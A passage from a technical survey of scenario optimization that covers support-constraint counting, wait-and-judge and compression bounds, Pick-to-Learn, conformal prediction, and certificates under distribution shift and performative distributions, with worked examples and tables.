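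Some increase in ε is therefore unavoidable when the user learns s only afterwards. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the curves require an ε of at least 1.7% for s = 1, while the theorem gives 2.0%. For a problem in one variable, ε is 1.4%. The increase is small because ε grows slowly as β shrinks. For s = 28, ε rises from 5.97% to 6.71%, the same increase that a user who knew s in advance would see by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁸.

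Campi and Garatti also show that no method could do much better without knowing more about the problem. Adding variables that have no effect turns a fully supported problem with s variables into one with d variables. The new problem still has s support constraints, and its violation probability still has the distribution from the 2008 theorem. A certificate valid for all problems therefore can't be lower than the last column of the table. It also can't be lower than the a priori level at every possible count at once, because that level is exact for fully supported problems. In the table, ε(101) is 16.3%, slightly above the 15.2% that the 2008 theorem certifies for 101 variables.

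### A sphere around 1,000 points in 100 dimensions

Campi and Garatti tested the theorem on the problem of finding the smallest sphere that contains 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The variables are the radius and the 100 coordinates of the centre, so d = 101. V is the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere.

In their run, 28 points lay on the surface of the sphere, and these were the support constraints. For β = 10⁻⁶ the results were:

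| Basis | Probability of falling outside |
|---|---|
| 2008 theorem with d = 101 | at most 15.17% |
| Wait-and-judge theorem with s = 28 | at most 6.71% |
| 2008 theorem, had the count of 28 been certain in advance | at most 5.97% |
| True value | 3.67% |

The true value was available because the points came from a known distribution, standard normal in each coordinate. The certificates did not use this information.

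They then repeated the experiment 500 times. The number of support constraints varied between 20 and 43, well below the maximum of 101. V was below ε(s) every time, as one would expect with β = 10⁻⁶, and on average it was 44% of ε(s). Much of the gap is the margin needed for such high confidence. Even a user who knew in advance that there would be 28 support constraints could certify only that V is at most 5.97%.

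The experiment used only one distribution. Under another, more points might lie on the surface, and the certificate would then be higher but still valid. It would be worse than the a priori level only if more than about 90 points lay on the surface.

### Non-degeneracy and counting

A problem is non-degenerate if, with probability 1, its support constraints alone give the same solution as all the sampled constraints. The proof requires this condition because it classifies samples by their support constraints, and those constraints must reproduce the solution.

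The condition fails if more constraints pass through the solution than are needed to determine it. In the earlier disk example, all four corners of a square lay on the rim, although two opposite corners were enough to determine the disk.

With continuous data, such coincidences have probability zero. Rounded data are more likely to cause trouble. For example, if x is the smallest number at least as large as each of 100 die rolls, then x will almost certainly be 6, with several sixes in the sample. Removing any one roll would leave x = 6, so there are no support constraints, although the sixes determine the solution.

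Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, replaced non-degeneracy with a condition that the user can check. If every active constraint in the sample is a support constraint, the user issues a certificate, and otherwise the user makes no claim. The probability of issuing a wrong certificate is then at most β, with a slightly higher ε(s) than in the 2016 theorem. In the preprint, they derive this from a bound that uses the number of active constraints in place of s. That bound does not require non-degeneracy, so a user with rounded data can apply it by counting all the active constraints.

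In a convex problem, only active constraints can be support constraints. The user removes them one at a time, solves the program again and checks whether the solution has changed. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) counts a scenario as a support constraint if removing it lowers the minimum cost. For the sphere, testing only the active constraints takes 28 further solves instead of 1,000. Usually all the active constraints are support constraints, so counting them is enough. If rounding errors leave it unclear whether a constraint is active, it is safer to count it, because ε(s) increases with s.

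### What β means once the count is known

β limits the probability of a wrong certificate over all the samples that might have been drawn, whatever their counts. It does not limit the probability of a wrong certificate among the samples with a particular count. In the problem with the curves, V is at least p whenever s = 1. If ε(1) is below p, every certificate issued after seeing one support constraint is wrong.

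The theorem ensures only that such counts are rare. The probability of seeing a count s and then issuing a wrong certificate is at most β. If the count has a 1% chance of occurring, the certificate is wrong in at most a fraction 100β of those cases, or one in 10,000 for β = 10⁻⁶. For the same β, the theorem gives no assurance about a count that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that the data alone cannot provide a guarantee for each count, but that adding mild prior information about the distribution of s can.

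The user also does not know s when choosing N. An algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) assumes a value of s, calculates how many scenarios it requires, draws them, solves the program and counts the actual support constraints. If there are more than assumed, the user needs a larger sample. β has to be divided among the rounds, as it is in repeated testing.

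### Lower and upper limits on the violation probability

The share of support constraints in a sample of N scenarios, s/N, is also a natural estimate of V, because its expected value equals the average V of a solution based on N − 1 scenarios. This follows from leaving out one scenario at a time, as in the 2005 proof about the average violation probability. For the sphere, s/N is 2.8%, while the true V is 3.67%.

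Garatti and Campi's 2019 article, which appeared in print in 2022, shows how far V can be from this estimate. For each s, they consider the equation

C(N, s) t^(N−s) = β/(2N) × Σ C(i, s) t^(i−s), summed over i = s, …, N − 1,

plus β/(6N) × Σ C(i, s) t^(i−s), summed over i = N + 1, …, 4N.

When s is less than N, the equation has two solutions for t ≥ 0. Subtracting the smaller from 1 gives an upper limit on V, and subtracting the larger gives a lower limit, which is set to zero if negative. With probability at least 1 − β, V lies between the two limits for the observed s.

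The sum over smaller samples determines the upper limit almost exactly as in the 2016 theorem, but with half of β. The sum over larger samples, of up to 4N scenarios, determines the lower limit. If V were very small, the same s scenarios would probably still determine the solution in a much larger sample. The terms for larger samples would then be far greater than the term for N, so the equation rules out such small values of V.

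For the sphere, with N = 1,000, s = 28 and β = 10⁻⁶, the limits are 0.8% and 6.8%.

Garatti and Campi tested the limits on points in 400 dimensions. The task was to find the smallest value for each coordinate that is at least as large as that coordinate of all 1,000 sampled points. Each solution value is the largest number seen in its coordinate, so s is the number of different points that have the largest value in at least one coordinate. They used two distributions:

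- All coordinates of a point were normally distributed and received the same extra shift, drawn uniformly between 0 and 5.
- The shift was zero for 99% of the points and normally distributed with standard deviation 2 for the other 1%.

They solved each problem 100,000 times. V behaved quite differently under the two distributions, and neither case matched the Beta distribution of a fully supported problem with 400 variables. But when they plotted V against s, both sets of results were concentrated in the theorem's band for β = 0.001. N and d are the same for both problems, but s shows where in the band a particular solution lies.

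### How quickly the limits close in

The limits can be calculated for larger samples in which 5% of the scenarios are support constraints. For β = 10⁻⁶ they are:

| N | s | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 3.2% | 7.2% |
| 16,000 | 800 | 4.0% | 6.1% |

Quadrupling the number of scenarios makes the band about half as wide. The margin of error in an opinion poll shrinks at about the same rate. In the scenario approach, however, the same data determine both the solution and the estimate of its risk, whereas pollsters fix their question before collecting answers.

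Garatti and Campi (2021), in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, proved that this holds in general. For s ≥ 1, both limits differ from s/N by at most

C (√s ln(1/β) + √s ln s + 1) / N,

where C is a constant that does not depend on s, N or β. If s stays the same as N grows, the width of the band shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If s grows in proportion to N, the width shrinks at least as fast as ln(N)/√N. In both cases the difference between V and s/N tends to zero, whatever the problem and the distribution.

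The formula is useful for showing the rate, but it is too loose for actual certificates. For N = 1,000 and s = 28, the explicit upper limit in the proof is about 15%, while solving the equation gives 6.8%.

### Accepting violations in a production plan

Garatti and Campi apply the limits to a manufacturer with 50 plants and two resources, using the same kind of production problem as Romao and colleagues. V is the probability that the plan needs more of a resource than is available.

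With 2,000 scenarios, the plan that satisfied every constraint produced 16.66 units and had four support constraints. For β = 10⁻⁶, V was therefore between 0 and 1.4%. The 2008 theorem with d = 50 would have given an upper bound of about 4.5%.

The manufacturer could now afford to take more risk. Instead of discarding scenarios by a rule, Garatti and Campi let the plan violate any constraint at a price:

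minimize c(x) + ρ Σ ξᵢ subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here ξᵢ measures how far the plan violates the constraint of scenario i, and ρ is the penalty per unit of violation. Lowering ρ never worsens the original objective and usually leads to more violations. The program remains convex.

The same two limits apply if s is the number of scenarios whose constraints the solution violates or meets with equality. This requires that, for any fixed decision, a new constraint has zero probability of holding with equality. The solution meets at most d constraints with equality, so s exceeds the number of violations by at most d. The limits do not contain a binomial factor like the one in the sampling-and-discarding theorem.

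The effect of a given ρ is hard to predict, so Garatti and Campi solved the problem for 22 values of ρ and compared output with the limits on V. They chose a plan with s = 46. Its output was 50% higher than the original plan's, and V was between 0.9% and 4.7%. All 22 pairs of limits hold at once with confidence at least 1 − 22β, or 99.998%.

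## Non-convex decisions and links with learning theory, 2018 to 2026

Apart from tests on fresh samples, most of the guarantees so far require convex constraints, because in a convex problem with d variables at most d sampled constraints can determine the solution. Many decision problems are not convex, such as choosing a whole number of trucks or training a neural network. From 2018 onwards, researchers extended these guarantees to such problems by counting, after solving the problem, how many scenarios are enough to reproduce the decision. Researchers in learning theory had long used the same idea.

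### Why d no longer limits the support constraints

*A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) includes the least common multiple as an example. The task is to find the smallest whole number x that is a multiple of every sampled δ. Suppose δ is equally likely to be any of the first million primes. The problem has one variable, and 270 scenarios would certify ε = 0.05 with β = 10⁻⁶ for a convex problem with d = 1.

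Here the solution from 270 draws is the product of the distinct primes in the sample. Removing a prime that occurs once divides the solution by that prime, so almost every draw is a support constraint. The solution fails for every prime outside the sample, so V is at least 99.97%.

The convex proof fails for non-convex decision sets because it uses points on the line segment between two decisions, and those points may not be allowed. For example, if a decision must be a multiple of 7, then 7 and 14 are allowed but no number between them is.

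A single non-convex term can have the same effect. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, give an example with three variables:

minimize z subject to z ≥ −√(x² + y²) and z ≥ x cos δᵢ + y sin δᵢ − 1 for i = 1, …, N.

The first constraint lets z fall as (x, y) moves away from the origin, and each scenario limits this movement in one direction. The best point therefore lies in the middle of the widest gap between the sampled directions. With five evenly spaced directions, the minimum is −0.55. Removing any one of them opens a gap twice as wide and lowers the minimum to −0.76, so all five are support constraints. The same happens with any larger number of evenly spaced directions.

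### A finite list of decisions

Suppose the user must choose from a finite list X of decisions. Adding up the probabilities for the separate decisions, as in sample average approximation, shows that some decision with V > ε satisfies all N sampled constraints with probability at most |X| (1 − ε)^N, where |X| is the length of the list. Because (1 − ε)^N is at most e^(−εN), this is no greater than β when

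N ≥ (1/ε) ln(|X|/β).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, 2,073 scenarios are enough for a list of 1,000 decisions, compared with 1,382 for a single decision. The guarantee covers every decision on the list that satisfies all the sampled constraints, so the user can choose among them by any criterion and does not need to find the optimum.

In principle the formula covers any decision a computer can store. Ten 64-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴⁰ possible combinations, so the formula requires 9,103 scenarios for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵. A convex problem with ten variables needs 581 for the same ε and β. The example with the primes is consistent with this, because the product of 270 such primes is far too large for a 64-bit number.

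The same addition of probabilities works for a finite number of scenario programs. Grammatico and colleagues solve M convex programs that have the same sampled constraints but different objectives, and add up their β's. The user can then minimize a non-convex function over all blends of the M solutions. By convexity, a blend can violate a constraint only if one of the solutions in it does, and every blend can be written using at most d + 1 of the solutions. If each solution has V ≤ ε, each blend therefore has V ≤ (d + 1)ε. With d = 10, certifying blends at 5% means certifying each solution at 0.45%, which takes about 11 times as many scenarios as certifying each solution at 5%.

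### A certificate for any decision rule

Campi and colleagues proved a theorem for any procedure that turns a sample into a decision, provided the decision satisfies all the sampled constraints. The procedure may be an exact optimizer or a heuristic that stops at a mediocre solution.

After making the decision, the user looks for a subsample from which the same procedure would produce the same decision. One way is to go through the scenarios one at a time, leave each one out and run the procedure again. If the decision stays the same, the scenario is dropped for good. Let s be the number of scenarios left at the end. The certified level is

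ε(s) = 1 − [β / (N C(N, s))]^(1/(N − s)) for s < N,

and ε(N) = 1. The theorem states that

probability that V(x*) > ε(s) ≤ β.

The subsample need not be the smallest possible. A larger one gives a higher ε(s), but the certificate remains valid.

The proof applies the counting argument behind the 2006 bound to every possible s. The probability of a wrong certificate is therefore at most

Σ C(N, s) (1 − ε(s))^(N−s), summed over s = 0, …, N − 1.

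The formula for ε(s) makes each of the N terms equal to β/N, so the total is β.

In the example with the primes, the 270 draws are usually all different. Then s = N and ε = 100%, which is a correct warning that the solution is nearly useless.

### Steering with whole-number inputs

Campi and colleagues tested the theorem on a control problem in which a system's state, a pair of numbers, should be as close to zero as possible after eight steps. At each step the controller applies a whole-number input from −5 to 5. The four coefficients that govern the system are uncertain. Solving the program with 1,000 sampled sets of coefficients gave the eight inputs that minimized the largest final deviation, h. The result was h = 0.0257, and three scenarios were enough to reproduce it.

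For N = 1,000, s = 3 and β = 10⁻⁶, C(N, s) is 166,167,000. The number in square brackets is 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸, its 997th root is 0.961, and ε = 3.9%. So the final deviation exceeds 0.0257 with probability at most 3.9%.

They compared this with an earlier limit on the number of support constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. If the constraints are otherwise convex, with d₁ ordinary and d₂ whole-number variables, the limit is (d₁ + 1)2^(d₂) − 1. Here the limit is 511, and using it in place of d in the 2008 formula gives an ε of about 58%. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, s was always between 3 and 7, and every certificate was correct.

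A simpler calculation gives a slightly better bound in this example. There are 11⁸ possible input sequences, or about 214 million. For each sequence, finding h is a convex problem in one variable, so the probability that V exceeds ε is at most 11⁸ (1 − ε)^1000. Setting this to 10⁻⁶ gives ε = 3.2%, which the user can calculate before solving the problem. But ε grows with the number of steps because there are more possible sequences. It reaches 12.5% with 50 inputs, whereas the 2018 certificate depends only on s.

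The 2018 formula is also much looser than the convex certificates. Some of this looseness is unavoidable for completely general rules, as Campi and colleagues show with random tangent lines to a circle. Their rule considers the points where two tangents cross and selects the one farthest from the centre that satisfies all the constraints. Two scenarios always determine this point, yet in 10 million simulated samples with N = 10, V exceeded some levels more often than the 2008 theorem allows for d = 2. This happens because a new tangent can change the decision even if the old decision satisfies its constraint. In optimization, convex or not, the decision cannot change in this way, because the best solution remains best after a constraint is added if it satisfies that constraint.

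### Compression in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied prediction rules determined by a few data points since 1986, when Littlestone and Warmuth defined compression schemes. A compression scheme keeps a small part of the training data and rebuilds the prediction rule from it. The remaining points do not affect the rule, so they act much like a test set. If the rule is right about all of them, it is probably right about most new cases.

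Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, study the procedure that selects data points separately from the rule built on those points. Their main condition, preference, is that removing points the procedure did not keep does not change which points it keeps. They bound the probability that adding a new data point to the kept set changes which points are kept. In a scenario program, a new scenario that violates the solution causes such a change, so the bound also applies to V.

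Let k be the number of points kept in this setting, and let t be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

C(N, k) t^(N−k) = β/N × Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k), summed over m = k, …, N − 1.

The certified level is ε(k) = 1 − t, and ε(N) = 1. The equation is almost the same as the one in the 2016 wait-and-judge theorem, but it requires neither convexity nor non-degeneracy. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives much lower levels than the 2018 formula:

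| Scenarios kept | 2018 formula | Compression equation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 11 | 7.7% | 4.0% |

The control problem is an optimization problem, so the lower level of 2.5% applies to it. The equation also works for rounded data. In the earlier example with 100 die rolls, which has no support constraints, a single six is enough to reproduce the solution, so k = 1 and ε is 18%.

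As N grows, ε(k) approaches k/N for any distribution. Under two further conditions, Campi and Garatti also derive a lower limit that approaches k/N. *Learning by Compression* (2026), a preprint from October, replaces the equation with an explicit bound of k/N plus a margin.

### A short proof, and why the bound cannot be improved

*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, preprint, September 2026) gives a proof that needs only counting. For simplicity, assume that no two scenarios are identical. Let p(k, m) be the probability both that a procedure applied to m scenarios keeps exactly the first k and that a new scenario would change this selection with probability above ε(k).

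Now add one more scenario to the m. For the first k to be the ones kept from the larger sample, they must, by preference, also be the ones kept from the smaller sample, and the new scenario must not change the selection. The second event has probability less than 1 − ε(k), so

p(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε(k)) p(k, m).

For any m, the probabilities C(m, k) p(k, m) sum to at most 1 over all k, because the events are disjoint. Averaging these sums over m = 0, …, N − 1 and multiplying by β therefore gives at most β. The inequality above bounds each p(k, m) in the average from below by a multiple of p(k, N), and the equation for ε(k) makes the resulting coefficient of p(k, N) exactly C(N, k). The sum of C(N, k) p(k, N) over k, which is the probability of a wrong certificate, is therefore at most β.

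They also construct a procedure for which the probability of a wrong certificate is arbitrarily close to β. It sorts N uniform draws from [0, 1] and compares the smallest with a number just above ε(0), the next with a number just above ε(1), and so on. It keeps draws until one exceeds its number. If it stops after keeping k draws, the probability that a new draw changes the selection is just above ε(k), so the certificate is wrong. If it keeps all N draws, ε is 100% and the certificate is trivially right. In a simulation with N = 10, β = 0.05 and a billion samples, it kept all ten draws in about 95% of cases.

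Therefore, no lower ε(k) can hold for every procedure that satisfies preference, but narrower classes can have better bounds. The constructed procedure usually keeps the entire sample, which a convex program with few variables never does. For such a program, the 2008 theorem can certify a lower level.

### Relaxing constraints at a price

The certificate also covers optimization with relaxation, in which the decision may violate sampled constraints for a penalty of ρ per unit of violation. Garatti and Campi had earlier certified convex problems of this type, including the production plan with 50 plants. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) removed both the convexity requirement and a condition on how often a constraint holds with equality.

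The user counts all the scenarios whose constraints the decision violates, plus further scenarios chosen so that the relaxed program returns the same decision when given only the counted scenarios. The total, s, replaces k in the compression equation.

The violated scenarios must count even if the decision could be reproduced without them. To prove the theorem, Garatti and Campi treat the number of violations as part of the decision. Adding a new scenario then changes this extended decision if and only if the original decision violates that scenario. In classification, Campi and Garatti likewise add the misclassified examples to the kept set.

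Their experiment was similar to the earlier control problem, with five inputs between −10 and 10 and more variable coefficients. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁷ the results were:

| ρ | Deviation limit h | Violated scenarios | s | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 7 | 3.58% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1 | 10 | 4.15% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 9 | 17 | 5.36% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 19 | 27 | 6.93% |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 99 | 148 | 22.38% |

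Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.1 reduces h by about 40% and raises ε by less than two percentage points. At ρ = 0.01, s includes 49 scenarios that the decision does not violate, although the program has only six variables besides the violations. All five levels hold at once with confidence 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The number of violations in each row is one less than 1/ρ. In this problem, lowering h by a small amount reduces the objective by that amount but adds ρ times that amount for each scenario above h. The best h therefore has about 1/ρ scenarios above it. At this h, the objective equals the average of the 1/ρ largest deviations, so at ρ = 0.1 the program chooses the inputs whose ten largest deviations have the lowest average. In a max-min problem, a program with the same penalty would maximize the average of the 1/ρ lowest utilities.

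### Relaxation compared with removing exactly k scenarios

Removing exactly k scenarios ignores how badly the decision performs in them. In the control problem, optimally removing nine scenarios would minimize the tenth-largest deviation, however large the nine above it became. Relaxation at ρ = 0.1 still takes all ten deviations into account, which helps if large failures are worse than small ones but hurts if the worst scenarios are faulty measurements.

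Relaxation also needs only one optimization for each ρ, whereas optimal removal must search through sets of scenarios. But a user who removes scenarios chooses k directly and knows ε before solving the problem. With relaxation, the user usually learns the number of violations and ε only from the solution.

The two methods give similar values of ε. In the earlier regression with 2,000 points and five variables, removing 90 points gave ε = 9.7% for β = 10⁻¹⁰. If a relaxed solution left 90 points outside the strip and five more points determined the strip, s would be 95 and the compression equation would give 8.9%. But the relaxed strip could be wider or narrower than the one found by removal. The same comparison can't be made for the control problem, because the theorem for arbitrary removal requires convexity.

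### Certifying another property after the design

A user may want to know about a property that was not part of the optimization. For example, a scenario program may find a controller that keeps every sampled system stable, and the user may then ask how often the controller keeps a system stable by a comfortable margin. Or the real goal may be non-convex, so the user designs with a convex substitute and then checks how well the result meets the real goal.

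The share of sampled systems that fail the new requirement is a biased estimate because the design used the same systems. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, a preprint from February 2026, Carè, Campi and Garatti correct for this bias. The user takes a set of scenarios that reproduces the decision, adds all other sampled scenarios in which the decision fails the new requirement, and enters the total number of scenarios in the compression equation.

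Suppose ten of 1,000 scenarios determine the controller and 30 others fail the requirement for a stability margin, for a total of 40. For β = 10⁻⁶, the probability that a new system fails the requirement is at most 8.4%. In the proof, the number of failures is again part of the decision.

The original design rule must still change its decision when a scenario violates its own constraints, and keep it when a scenario satisfies them. The new property need not meet this condition. Under additional assumptions, Carè and colleagues also derive lower limits. A user can estimate the whole distribution of a decision's cost by applying the bound to a series of cost thresholds. Each additional property or threshold adds another β to the total risk of a wrong certificate.

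### Pick-to-Learn

Most training methods for neural networks use every data point, so they have no small subsample that reproduces the result. Paccagnan and colleagues solved this problem with Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that wraps around any training method and forces it to depend on a limited number of points. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Start with an initial model and an empty set of picked examples.
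2. Evaluate the model on all the data, and pick the example with the largest loss.
3. Train the model on the picked examples only.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the model makes no errors on the examples it has not picked.

The final model depends only on the picked examples and the initial model. The procedure would not have stopped at this model if the data had included an example the model gets wrong, so the probability of an error is at most the probability that a new example changes the picked set. Paccagnan and Tirlea note that the procedure satisfies the preference property, so the compression equation applies. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) describes Pick-to-Learn as the first compression scheme for deep neural networks.

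The earlier problem of covering numbers with an interval illustrates the procedure. Suppose 1,000 draws from [0, 1] range from 0.001 to 0.998. The initial model is the single point 0.5, the loss is a draw's distance from the interval, and training returns the smallest interval that contains 0.5 and the picked draws. The first pick is 0.001, which gives the interval from 0.001 to 0.5. The second is 0.998. The interval now contains all the draws, so the procedure stops. The two picks are also the support constraints of the shortest interval. For β = 10⁻⁶ the certificate is 2.2%. The 2008 theorem gives a tighter 1.7% because it relies on knowing in advance that two scenarios will determine the interval.

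For a larger model, suppose the procedure stops after picking 500 of 10,000 images. With β = 10⁻⁶, the error probability for a new image is at most 6.3%. The user can train on all the images if necessary and needs no separate test set.

The number of picks cannot be known beforehand, and a large number weakens the certificate. Mislabelled examples are one likely cause of a large number, because each one must be picked unless the model predicts its wrong label. Training can also be slow, since picking 500 examples one at a time means training the model 500 times. A model trained on 500 images may also be less accurate than one trained on all 10,000.

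### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also gives guarantees that don't require knowing the distribution. It turns a single prediction into a set that contains the true value with a stated probability, called the coverage.

In the split version, the user trains a model on one part of the data and keeps the remaining N examples for calibration. Each calibration example receives a score that measures how wrong the model was on it, such as the size of the error. The user discards the r largest scores and takes the next largest as the threshold. For a new case, the prediction set contains every value whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the score is the size of the error, this set is an interval around the model's prediction.

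Finding the threshold is a scenario program with one variable, whose solution is the smallest number no less than any of the scores kept. V is the probability that the prediction set misses the true value. Calafiore (2026) explains in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* that if the scores have a continuous distribution, V has exactly the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and N − r. This matches the result for discarding r of N draws when d = 1. With 1,000 calibration examples and r = 20, V averages 21/1,001, or 2.1%, and exceeds 5% with probability below 10⁻⁶.

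The two fields often report different features of this distribution. Conformal guarantees commonly concern average coverage. For 90% coverage with 1,000 calibration examples, the user can discard the 99 largest scores, and V then averages just under 10%. But V exceeds 10% for nearly half of all possible calibration samples. A scenario certificate would require more cautious settings to keep V below 10% with high confidence for the user's one sample.

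The methods also use data differently. Split conformal prediction fixes the model first and uses the calibration data only to choose a threshold, so the number of parameters in the model does not affect the guarantee. The second step of the FAST algorithm similarly adjusts the level of a fixed decision. An ordinary scenario program instead uses all the data to choose every variable, and its certificate depends on how many scenarios determine the result.

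### An exact law for a random number of support constraints

The Beta distribution is exact when the number of determining scenarios is always the same. Calafiore, in a preprint from September 2026, derives the exact distribution of V when this number varies. Let s be the number of determining scenarios in the user's sample, and let pₙ(s) be the probability that a sample of n scenarios has exactly s of them. Then, among samples of size N with the observed s,

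average of (1 − V)^M = [p_(N+M)(s) / p_N(s)] × C(N, s) / C(N + M, s) for every M ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the probability that the decision satisfies M new scenarios. The right-hand side comes from drawing N + M scenarios at once and choosing N of them at random for the design. The decision satisfies the other M exactly when all the determining scenarios of the combined sample are among the chosen N. If the combined sample has s determining scenarios, this happens with probability C(N, s)/C(N + M, s). The probabilities p account for how often the combined sample and the original sample have s determining scenarios. As in the 2008 proof, the values of the left-hand side for all M determine the distribution of V.

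The law requires the decision to satisfy the left-out scenarios exactly when none of them is a determining scenario. Removing satisfied, non-determining scenarios must also leave the set of determining scenarios unchanged. The law does not require convexity. If pₙ(s) is the same for every sample size from N upwards, the first factor is 1, and V has the Beta distribution with parameters s and N − s + 1. Fully supported problems and split conformal prediction meet this condition.

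The correction can be large otherwise. In the earlier one-variable example, each scenario imposes no constraint with probability 0.98 and otherwise requires x ≥ δ, with δ uniform on [0, 1]. The user minimizes x ≥ 0 with N = 10 scenarios. The calculations for the two possible values of s are:

| s | Average V from the exact law | Average V from the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
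| 1 | 0.97% | 9.1% |

For s = 0, no sampled scenario imposes a constraint, so pₙ(0) = 0.98ⁿ and the formula gives 0.98^M for every M. V is therefore exactly 2%, the correct value for x = 0. For s = 1, the Beta distribution overstates the average by a factor of about nine, because most samples of ten have no determining scenario and the few that have one are unusual.

Garatti and Campi had already shown that the data alone cannot support a guarantee for each observed count. Calafiore identifies the missing information as the probabilities pₙ(s) for sample sizes from N upwards. The user can calculate or bound these probabilities in some problems, and can estimate them with a simulator by solving the problem for many samples of different sizes. A user with a single set of observations and no other knowledge must rely on the guarantee that holds over all possible counts together.

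## When the samples misrepresent what the solution will face, 2006 to 2026

The scenario certificates are distribution-free, meaning they hold for any distribution P, known or unknown. But the scenarios and the future cases must come from the same P. For example, the largest of 270 draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has a certified violation level of 5% with β = 10⁻⁶. If future values are uniform on [0, 2] instead, they exceed that maximum at least half the time. The theorem is still correct, but its guarantee applies only to the old distribution, so drawing more scenarios from that distribution doesn't help.

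### Correcting for a shifted distribution

Let Q be the distribution that future cases follow. The total variation distance τ between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A violation of the constraint by x is one such event, so

violation probability under Q ≤ V(x) + τ.

This holds for every x at once, so a solution certified at ε under P is certified at ε + τ under Q, with the same β. The correction works for all the certificates described so far, convex or not.

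Suppose 3% of a hospital's future patients belong to a group missing from its records, and the rest resemble past patients. Then τ is at most 0.03, so a certified level of 5% becomes 8%, and one of 0.1% becomes 3.1%, almost all of it due to the shift. A user who instead knows that no event has become more than twice as likely can double ε, which turns 0.1% into 0.2%.

Total variation distance does not measure how far values have moved. Suppose a sensor rounds a continuous quantity to the nearest 0.01. A rounded reading is a multiple of 0.01 with probability 1, while the true value is one with probability 0. The total variation distance is therefore 1, which makes the correction useless even though no reading is wrong by more than 0.005.

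Ambiguous chance constraints can handle such small movements. They require the violation probability to be at most ε under every distribution in a given set, such as all those within some distance of P. A sampled version from 2006 uses the Prohorov metric for this distance. Two distributions are within Prohorov distance r if their draws can be paired so that the paired values are more than r apart with probability at most r.

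The user samples from P but enforces the constraint for every value within distance r of each scenario. These enlarged constraints are still convex in x, so the 2008 theorem applies to them. With confidence 1 − β, the solution violates the enlarged constraint of a new draw from P with probability at most ε. A draw from Q can cause a violation only if it lies more than r from its partner or the solution violates the partner's enlarged constraint. The violation probability under Q is therefore at most ε + r.

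For the rounded readings, no pair is more than 0.005 apart, so nothing needs to be added to ε. To cover future values, the user adds 0.005 to the largest reading. In general, each scenario requires solving a small robust problem, and the decision becomes more cautious.

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) uses a set of distributions around the sample itself. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If this average is w, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction w/r of the probability moves farther than r. Enlarging each constraint by r therefore also protects against a Wasserstein shift of w from P, but the bound on the violation probability rises from ε to ε + w/r.

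A sample from P contains no information about Q, so the user must use other knowledge to choose the size of the shift. If enough cases from Q are available, testing the solution on them avoids this problem.

### Distributions that react to the decision

A decision can change the distribution, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a new filter. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) write P_x for the distribution that results from decision x.

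Suppose the task is again to find the smallest x that covers δ, but δ is uniform on [0, 1 + x/2]. Before any decision is in use, x = 0 and δ lies between 0 and 1. A user who knew this distribution would choose x = 0.95 for ε = 0.05. Once x = 0.95 is in use, δ ranges up to 1.475 and the violation probability is 36%.

A performative solution is a decision that remains optimal under the distribution it causes. Here it must equal the 95% point of the uniform distribution on [0, 1 + x/2], which gives x = 1.81. In general, a performative solution need not have the lowest objective value among decisions that satisfy the chance constraint under the distributions they cause, because the definition holds the distribution fixed when comparing alternatives.

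One way to find it is to respond repeatedly to the current distribution. In the example this gives 0.95, 1.40, 1.62, 1.72 and so on, and each step multiplies the distance to 1.81 by 0.475. Zhu and Han prove that such a process converges whenever this factor, K, is below 1. K is small if the decision affects the distribution only weakly. If δ ranged up to 1 + 1.2x instead, K would be 1.14 and each response would require a larger x than the last.

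Their scenario algorithm needs no model of how the distribution reacts:

1. Put the current decision into use and draw scenarios from the distribution that results.
2. Solve the scenario program for these scenarios to obtain the next decision.
3. Repeat with more scenarios.

The proof that the decisions converge to the performative solution with probability 1 assumes that the scenario solution approaches the chance-constrained optimum as N grows. But the solution of a program that enforces every scenario usually approaches the robust optimum instead. In the example, the largest draw approaches 1 + x/2 as N grows, so the decisions approach x = 2, where violations never occur. To reach 1.81, the user would have to discard a share of the scenarios that approaches ε.

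Each round's certificate applies to the distribution caused by the previous decision. Zhu and Han also assume that moving the decision in use by a distance r changes the violation probability of any fixed decision by at most Lr. Adding this bound to the certified level ε gives a level of ε + Lr for the new decision under its own distribution. In the example, L is 0.5, so if the last round changed x by 0.01, a certified level of 5% becomes 5.5%.

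One example of the method is a filter that blocks malicious prompts to a language model while attackers rewrite their prompts in response. In simulation, the filter and the prompts settled into a stable state. This is weak evidence about real attackers, because the formula for the attackers' response makes prompts easier to classify correctly, whereas a real attacker would want to make them harder to classify.

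### Constraints known only through estimates

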